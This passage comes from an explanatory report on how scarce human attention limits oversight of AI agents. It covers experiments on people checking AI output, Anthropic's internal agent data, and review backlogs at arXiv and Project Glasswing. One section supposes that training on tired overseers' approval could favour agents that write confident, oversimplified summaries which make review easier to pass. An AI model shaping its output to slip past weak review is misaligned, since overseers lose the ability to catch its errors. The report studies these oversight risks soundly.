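Some people will stay careful without a bonus because they take pride in their work or fear losing their job. People also differ in how well they can check, and Huang and colleagues show that small differences between workers can produce very different behavior. In their example, people are right 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. Suppose two workers are both poor at spotting AI errors. The one who needs 1.3 units of effort to do the task does it by hand. The one who needs 1.5 units gives it to the AI, checks nothing and succeeds only 65% of the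 time. A third worker also needs 1.5 units and gives the task to the AI, but is much better at spotting errors, catches about 60% of them and succeeds 81% of the time.

Of the two people who use the AI, one has become the company's best worker and the other its worst. Together they succeed 73% of the time on average, so a company that looked only at the average would think AI had changed very little.

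### What happened when recruiters got better AI

The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran the best-known experiment on whether good AI makes people careless. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each candidate's math ability was above a certain level, and Dell'Acqua knew the answers because the applications came from an international test of adult skills. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was and paid them a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments.

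| | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| AI that is always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 60% more time on each application than those with the better AI. This is fairly strong evidence that people put in less effort when they have better AI. The evidence that this made them less accurate is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference.

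Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a more serious problem for the idea that companies should use worse AI. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, about 11 points more than the recruiters who used it, so they would have done better by always following it. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to about 85%.

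Dell'Acqua's theory does not account for this because it assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer. The recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so more effort was unlikely to improve on an AI that was right 85% of the time. The paradox of the careless overseer matters only where a careful overseer would improve the result. The billing engineer knows what the company promised its customers, but the recruiters had no such advantage.

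Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words, so it isn't clear whether recruiters reacted to the AI's accuracy or to its description.

### Radiologists who knew something the AI didn't

Radiologists are a better test because they often have information that an AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

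The AI predicted more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists had something useful to add.

They had trouble combining the two. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own even when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and so does the AI. Two independent opinions would justify raising the estimate to 84%, but if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the right estimate stays close to 70%.

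Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually leave a case entirely to the radiologist or entirely to the AI, unless they can correct these mistakes. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, has suggested that a slightly less accurate AI might work better with a radiologist if it learns from information the radiologist hasn't seen.

The study's AI dates from 2019 and only classifies images. The recruiters' AI was also a simple prediction program. Neither could explain its reasoning or answer a question, so the exact results may not apply to current models. But similar results appeared well beyond these two professions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, while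 results were better in tasks that involved creating content. People and AI together also tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. Those experiments, too, mostly predate AI agents.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a newer experiment on fact-checking, again found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a planned second round in which 2,000 people would assess claims with different amounts of AI information.

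The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases to give them. This is good news for a company with scarce overseers, as long as the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

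The recruiters and radiologists were using predictions to make decisions, and they overruled good advice too often. People who oversee agents usually review finished work that looks convincing, and they seem more likely to accept bad output.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's output was either correct, visibly failed, or contained a silent defect (an error with no obvious sign). The researchers tracked participants' behavior, gaze and confidence. People often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. In an earlier study with 12 people, users accepted plausible output without evaluating it thoroughly and realized this only afterward.

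Some of the 36 checked but ran generic tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. This is a problem for the contract models, in which more effort always catches more errors. A $2,500 bonus might persuade the billing engineer to spend an hour testing a refund change, but the tests will miss the error if they all use customers who cancel on the first of the month and it affects only those who cancel mid-month.

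People also miss errors planted in human work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted. Peer reviewers are experts, but they are busy, mostly unpaid and unlikely to expect a planted flaw. An overseer with a long queue of agents' changes to review works under some of the same conditions.

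### Does overseeing AI wear down skill?

An overseer who stays attentive may still get worse at the job. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

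A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, and it occurred in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so something else that changed at the clinics could explain part of the fall. The comparison also leaves out how many growths the doctors found when they used the AI. If the AI helps enough, patients may be better off overall even though the doctors have become worse at working without it.

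Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is general and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare emergencies when they have to take over. An engineer who only approves refund code gradually forgets how the billing system works and becomes worse at judging the next change.

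They also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favor agents that produce confident, oversimplified summaries, and those summaries will make the next review even less careful.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites comes from students writing essays, people using chatbots or developers describing their own experience, and none of it measures how many errors a professional overseer catches after a year of reviewing agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan that an agent is already carrying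 out. That may be true, but reviewing finished changes one at a time is more like judging a search result.

### How much practice would keep people skilled?

*The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates how many cases people need to work on to keep their skill. In its model, people learn when they work on a case where the AI fails, and they lose skill on every case they leave to the AI. The share of cases they have to work on is

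$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much skill a person gains from a failure, and γ is how much they lose from a case they leave to the AI. If one failure teaches as much as ten such cases erase, people have to work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, 91% when it fails 1% of the time, and 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine in ten. At that point, the department saves almost no human time by using AI.

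That result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI got right. The paper shows that if they do learn from these cases, more reliable AI still requires more practice, unless people learn exactly as much from a correct case as from a failure. But the increase can be trivial. If people learn half as much from a correct case, they have to work on 15% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time and 17% when it almost never fails. An hour or so of unaided work a day might then be enough.

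Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for refund code. A company could find out by having its engineer write some changes without an agent and testing whether this helps the engineer catch more errors in the agents' work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular unaided work. They also suggest breaks, task rotation, and having overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They propose planting errors, mainly to show when someone needs a rest or retraining, but warn that managers could misuse the results to monitor employees.

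### What has helped people catch more errors?

A company can calculate what better oversight is worth. If its agents get 2% of changes wrong and each error costs $5,000, raising the engineer's catch rate from 60% to 80% saves $20 a change, or $20,000 a month on 1,000 changes. That would pay for a lot of training and equipment, but it is harder to know what would raise the catch rate.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display to help people check an agent's work. It spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is valuable, but an engineer who feels more confident without being more accurate may stop asking colleagues for a second opinion.

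Worse AI led Dell'Acqua's recruiters to spend 60% more time, but raised their share of correct decisions by only one percentage point, which may have been chance. Clinical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, which suggests that the billing company should give its engineer easy access to customers' contracts and past complaints. None of these experiments tested whether larger bonuses, planted errors, breaks or regular unaided work help overseers catch more errors, so the contracting paradox and its remedies are still mostly predictions.

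The largest measured gains come from adding more AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

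Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot when human attention is scarce. Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 monthly changes contain errors, and an AI checker catches 71% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the correct changes. It would flag about 63 changes, including 14 with errors. The engineer could review those 63 at $40 each for about $2,500, instead of spending $40,000 to review all 1,000. If the engineer recognized every error among them, the company would catch 14 errors, compared with 12 when the engineer reviews everything and catches 60%.

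The checker would also make the engineer easier to motivate. More than a fifth of the flagged changes would contain an error, so under the assumptions of the bonus example, the bonus needed for a careful check would fall from $125 to about $11. The engineer would also get more practice with real mistakes in each hour of review.

But the engineer would no longer see the other 937 changes, and about six of them would contain errors. Spot-checking a few of those changes each week, including some with planted errors, would help show whether the checker was getting worse.

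## Company records: what happens where agents outnumber people

The fullest record of a company running large numbers of agents with its own money at stake comes from Wilmers and colleagues' study of their own employer, Anthropic. They interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, agent session logs, calendars, Slack activity, staff surveys and interviewers' notes on job candidates. Anthropic has an interest in its agents looking useful, and it published only totals and charts, which outsiders can't check against the underlying data.

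### Six agent hours for every human hour

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six hours for every hour of staff time. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to one.

An agent hour is a rough unit, though. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers counted the time of any helpers an agent starts, left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. An agent that runs six helpers for an hour therefore logs at least six hours. If employees work 60 hours a week instead, the ratio falls from six to four.

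Even so, machine input at Anthropic has clearly grown much faster than human attention. The economic models describe this situation, so the company is a good place to look for the effects they predict.

### What the waiting agents show

Anthropic's agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. This share depends heavily on how many agents people start, so it is weaker evidence that human attention limits output than it may seem.

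Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the billing engineer's attention before it can continue.

| Agents running | Share of time each agent isn't working | Answers the engineer gives per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4 |
| 3 | 33% | 12 |
| 10 | 80% | 12 |
| 30 | 93% | 12 |

Three agents keep the engineer fully busy. Adding seven more raises the waiting share to 80% without increasing output. Starting an agent takes very little effort, so a sensible engineer may start more than anyone could attend to.

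The same 80% could arise without a shortage of attention. If the engineer runs one agent and leaves its question unanswered for 40 minutes because it doesn't seem important, the agent also works for 10 minutes and waits for 40. A queue only shows that people are scarce if the waiting work was worth doing, and the logs don't record its value.

Overnight waits could also inflate the 80% figure. Suppose an agent works for two hours during the day, waits a total of half an hour for answers, and asks its last question at 6 p.m. If the engineer replies at 9 the next morning, the agent has spent 89% of the time waiting. Without the overnight wait, the share would be 20%. The count of agent hours excludes such long waits, but if the 80% figure includes them, it partly measures the time engineers are off work.

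Agents also make the shortage worse by presenting minor and important questions as equally urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. Suppose ten questions are waiting, one worth $1,000 to the company and nine worth $10 each. An engineer with time to answer only one produces $1,000 of value by choosing the right question, but an average of $109 by choosing at random. If agents could identify the most valuable question, the engineer's time would be about nine times as productive.

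### More than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take each person to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Reading time per person | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
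| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read all of the agents' output. One who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it, and one who read for an hour a day would get through about 1%. These figures show that people can check only a small part of the output by reading it. They don't measure how much attention the work requires, because nobody needs to read everything an agent writes.

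This seems to me the more informative of the two measures for oversight. It doesn't depend on when people go home, and it implies that engineers at Anthropic must already handle nearly all of their agents' output by relying on something other than reading it, such as tests, summaries or other agents.

### Managing the agents

Employees have responded by developing ways to manage their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Meta-work includes writing instructions for agents, planning jobs that several agents will share, having one agent review another and setting up monitors. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, based on an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Employees had also written 8,500 sets of permanent instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier, according to *The Agent Workforce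 Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

Employees who spend scarce time building monitoring tools to save attention probably think attention is worth saving. Their choice to build these tools is better evidence that attention is highly valued than the waiting agents are. It isn't conclusive, since one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, and people under that pressure might build tools that save nobody any time.

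The 22% also combines two different responses. A dashboard that shows the engineer which agents are stuck helps one person oversee more work, while an agent that reviews another agent's code may mean that no person looks at the code. A company investing in its overseers and a company replacing them could therefore report the same rise in meta-work.

Employees are also spending more time in meetings. The median rose by 20% in a year, and by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes more discussion. If so, some of the time agents save is going into deciding what to do, as the focus mechanism predicts. But the company tripled in size during that year, and people in larger companies usually have more meetings.

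One staffing figure fits the theory less well. Anthropic has 17 engineers for every product manager, and the ratio has been rising. Product managers help decide what to build, so if those decisions were the main constraint, we might expect Anthropic to hire relatively more of them. This surprised Hochstein too. Perhaps engineers now make more of the decisions themselves, or something else is the main constraint.

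### Did the agents raise output?

Output per person rose in every job where Anthropic counts it. The table compares 2026 with December 2025, using figures from Dominguez. A commit is a saved set of changes to code. The last column is based on the earlier models. In those models, if σ is 1/2 and the human steps don't change, unlimited machine input can double output only if those steps made up at most half of the original cost.

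| Measure | Increase | Largest possible human share of the original cost, if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per engineer | 5.1 times | 20% |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 times | 32% |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times | 32% |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times | 59% |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times | 71% |

A weak-link model predicts this order. Salespeople and recruiters spend much of their time talking to people, which agents don't do for them, so faster agents help them less. One salesperson estimated that Claude had taken over about 20% of their earlier tasks, and another now talks to 30% more customers.

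However, the counts may be poor measures of output. Agents could divide the same work into more commits, and Dominguez trusts the commit count the least. Demand for Anthropic's products was also growing quickly, which makes deals easier to close with or without agents. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's caution that more code isn't necessarily better code.

The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, to separate the effect of agents from that of growth. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method removes permanent differences between engineers and changes that affect everyone in the same month. For example, if adopters went from 20 commits a month to 50 while the others went from 20 to 25, the estimated effect of agents would be 25 additional commits a month,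 not 30.

Output rose sharply after engineers adopted agents, but the researchers acknowledge that adoption wasn't random. An engineer might have tried an agent in the same month they started a large new project, when they would have written more code anyway. The comparison could also be misleading if the 74 non-adopters reviewed the adopters' code. Time spent reviewing would have reduced the non-adopters' own output, making agents look more productive than they were.

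The study found no sign that agents write worse code. Engineers deleted or reversed agent-written and handwritten code at about the same rate, comparing code from the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. However, engineers may have given agents the easier work.

It is also weak evidence of how much checking the code needs. If engineers later reverse 2% of changes, an engineer who makes 100 changes has two bad ones and an engineer who makes 510 has about ten. Engineers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer if they read less of the code. A stable rate could therefore mean that the agents are reliable or that people are checking less.

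### Fewer juniors and more judgment

Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%. Outside the technical departments, juniors still make up about a quarter of hires. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

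These are shares, and the number of juniors has probably risen. Anthropic tripled in size while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees, so it has about 2.75 times as many technical staff as before. If all these figures cover roughly the same period, the number of junior technical employees grew by about 80%. The number of experienced employees grew much faster.

That fits a higher price for judgment, but the share of senior hires would also rise if agents had taken over junior work and the value of senior judgment hadn't changed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. His remark supports the first explanation, but it is one executive's opinion, and he gave no figure.

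Senior jobs may also be hard to automate for reasons other than judgment. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who started as a junior staffer at the White House Council of Economic Advisers and later led it, thinks AI could now do 95% of the junior job but not the chair's. He says this is because the junior analyzes data and writes, while the chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. A company that hires more senior people might therefore be paying for conversations that an agent can't have, and getting their good judgment as well.

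Anthropic's interview notes show more directly what managers look for. The researchers ran several thousand of them through an automatic classifier. Between 2024 and 2026, comments about autonomy and judgment grew the most in assessments of technical candidates, while comments about knowledge of a particular field made up a smaller share. Mentions of AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% of assessments for technical candidates and from about 7% to 28% for others, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

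The lower emphasis on specialist knowledge is odd, because Anthropic's own study of Claude Code found that agents did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. One hiring manager wanted people who could move between fields, because models would remain better at some things than at others. That makes sense for a company whose agents improve every few months, but would make less sense for the billing company, whose engineer is useful mainly for knowing what it promised its customers.

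Anthropic also gets overseers by moving existing employees into new roles. One team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it began using AI for this and switched to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its performance. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. These moves give the company more overseers now, but they don't replace the junior jobs in which future overseers would have learned. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of the company's measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

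### Attention at 58 other companies

Anthropic is an unusual employer, so its 66 interviews at 58 other companies are a useful supplement. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development and customer service. These figures don't test the theory, because a company that can produce more per person may hire fewer people whether or not its overseers have become scarce.

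The interviews are more useful for showing how companies waste attention. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", in which a heavy user of AI sends the IT team seven pages of generated instructions or has Claude email the whole company. If 100 colleagues each spend ten minutes working out what an email means, a message that took seconds to produce uses almost 17 hours of their time. One exasperated colleague announced that they would no longer read AI emails.

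So people can use up a company's scarce attention without losing anything themselves. Agents make this worse because writing used to take the sender time too, which discouraged seven-page messages. Employees without programming experience also build their own software now, and somebody has to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruiting dashboard this way but gave up after working out the cost.

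Employees keep some of the time that AI saves. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs. Among uses of AI with an identifiable benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees. Employees who expect the company to take any time they save have good reason to hide it, and the company then can't tell how much attention it has available.

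Not every company responds by hiring fewer beginners. At law firms where AI now drafts some documents, junior lawyers review the drafts with senior ones to develop their judgment. This takes more human time per draft but is meant to produce better reviewers later. The interviews don't show how common this practice is or whether it works.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that new users let the agent take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. These figures measure how much people let agents do without asking, not how many overseers a company hires.

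Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next. The Decoder emphasized that the difference was small. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run to the end, though their rate of interruption was nearly double that of new users.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking each action and step in when they need to. That would be a different and possibly better form of oversight, since people tire easily of approving actions. But interruptions can rise even if people correct the agent less, because users who have turned off permission requests have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that a new user could refuse when asked.

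Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user interrupts 5 and refuses an action in another 10, for a total of 15 corrections. An experienced user who gets no approval requests interrupts 9 and makes no other corrections. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but makes 40% fewer corrections. Measuring whether oversight got weaker would require counting refusals as well as interruptions, and preferably the mistakes that nobody stopped.

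The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most people who let the agent act freely still saw the result within a minute and decided what to do next. They had moved from checking each action to checking each turn, much like a firm that checks only the end of a chain. This works well for drafting code that someone will read before using it, but badly for deleting customer records, which takes much less than 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long.

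The comparison between new and experienced users has its own problems. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences. If cautious people are more likely to stop using the product, those who remain after 750 sessions will also be less cautious on average, even if nobody has changed their habits.

The agents in the study deferred less in the sense that they waited for fewer decisions, but they still stopped when someone interrupted them. Correcting them therefore depends on someone watching, and an engineer running ten agents can't watch them all.

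### Looking for the price of an overseer's hour

If overseers' time has become more valuable, that might show up in their pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the best payroll evidence on AI. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

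The employment gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Where people mostly use AI to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. In a summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that experienced workers are gaining ground in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This is what one would expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge and makes experience more valuable.

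Other explanations remain possible. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work and overhiring at technology companies. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it.

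Household surveys show something similar but weaker. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a new job in those occupations than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall.

These patterns began too early for the need to oversee agents to fully explain them. Dominguez cites a study of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms in which junior employment at companies that adopted AI began to fall behind in early 2023. AI could draft text and code by then, but hardly any company had agents working for hours at a time. A shortage of overseers therefore can't have started the gap, though it may have widened it since.

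Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employ, with little sign of a change in base pay. This is some evidence against a large general rise in the price of experienced judgment. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior engineer's earnings. For an engineer with a $200,000 salary and $100,000 a year in shares, doubling the shares would raise total pay by a third without changing base pay.

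None of these studies isolates the price of the time people spend overseeing agents. They don't separate people who review agents' work from others in the same occupation, and an engineer's pay covers everything the engineer does. Even complete records of total pay would not show any value that the employer keeps.

A company like Anthropic could measure the price more directly by relieving some randomly chosen engineers of five hours of meetings a week and counting how much more of their agents' work customers use. If those five hours put ten more refund fixes into use, each worth $300, an hour of the engineer's attention is worth $600, even if the company pays $100 for it.

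## Case reports: what institutions did when human review ran short

Few institutions know what an hour of their reviewers' time is worth, but several have had to respond when AI produced more work than people could check. Some limited the work coming in, some looked for more reviewers, and some let machines do the checking.

### Rationing papers at arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is real research. Until recently, they could keep up because writing a paper took a long time. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

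Moderators at arXiv are unpaid, so a shortage of their time can't raise their wages and instead delays other people's papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was sending in many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Its earlier measures were narrower. It stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop. Boboris calls the new cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

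A cap on submissions saves moderators' attention by making authors do some of the selecting. Someone who would have sent ten papers has to choose two, so moderators have eight fewer to check. But the cap also prevents a careful researcher with three good papers from submitting the third, while someone with one worthless paper can still submit it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, even though AI lets researchers get real results faster.

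Submissions kept rising after the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). They had doubled in two years, or about 3% a month, so the cap caused no obvious break in the trend. Most scientists had never submitted more than two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also noticed that the limit applies to the person submitting, so co-authors in large collaborations can take turns.

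One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total number of papers may be the wrong measure. If fewer papers now come from the authors who took the most moderator time, moderators could be better off even with more papers overall. Waiting times for good papers would be a better test.

### More security flaws than anyone can confirm

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in important software. Much of that software is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code. The maintainers of open-source programs are often volunteers.

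By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws no longer limited progress, but verifying, reporting and fixing them did. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count for open-source software, which stood as follows on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
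| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 629 |

People had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Over 4,000 confirmed flaws had not been reported, partly because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them. A reported flaw then has to wait for a maintainer to fix it. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

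Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed candidate vulnerabilities is growing. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated October 8, reports more than 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the company had nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

Critics and supporters disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in the answer.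 By either count, maintainers have fixed less than 2% of the candidates.

It is also unclear how much of this queue is urgent. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may be minor, or maintainers may have fixed the dangerous ones in time. The count is weak evidence about the thousands of unpublished findings.

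### Why more money adds few reviewers

Anthropic hired six outside firms to review findings and supported a project that helps maintainers sort through reports. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes a $35 million fund for organizations that help maintainers, following $4 million in direct donations.

At $100 an hour, $4 million would buy 40,000 hours of work, or roughly one hour for each candidate. The $35 million is in Claude credits, so it buys more AI work. The credits can still help if Claude drafts good fixes or rules out false alarms, but they will make the queue longer if they mainly pay for more scanning.

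Projects also can't quickly hire the right kind of reviewer, even when they have the money. Górny (2026) writes in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers have to decide how serious a flaw is, whether a proposed fix works without breaking something else, and whether to reject the report. The answers often depend on how people use the software. For example, a request that slows a program is a nuisance on a laptop but can be an attack on a public website.

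Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, adds that outside researchers can't do much of this sorting unless the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language and told new team members that they owed every vulnerability report a prompt response. Now that anyone can get similar reports from an AI model, Valsorda thinks this duty may no longer apply. But attackers can use the same models, so ignoring the reports doesn't make the flaws less dangerous.

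Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have started to ration their attention. According to the Atlantic Council, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Since October 26, Cornelißen reports, the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues. This gives up some secrecy, but maintainers now have to handle only the most serious flaws privately.

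### Moving the check to someone else

Anthropic also built a service, *OSS Scanner*, that bypasses its own human reviewers and sends reports to enrolled projects as soon as a scan finishes. The company says it built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers have to sign up, so they take on the extra work by choice.

When Anthropic sends reports without checking them first, it saves its reviewers' time but shifts much of the work to the maintainer, who still has to check each one. Suppose a maintainer spends an hour on each of 100 reports. The maintainer wastes six hours if 94% describe real flaws, as in the findings that outside firms reviewed, but 76 hours if only 24% do.

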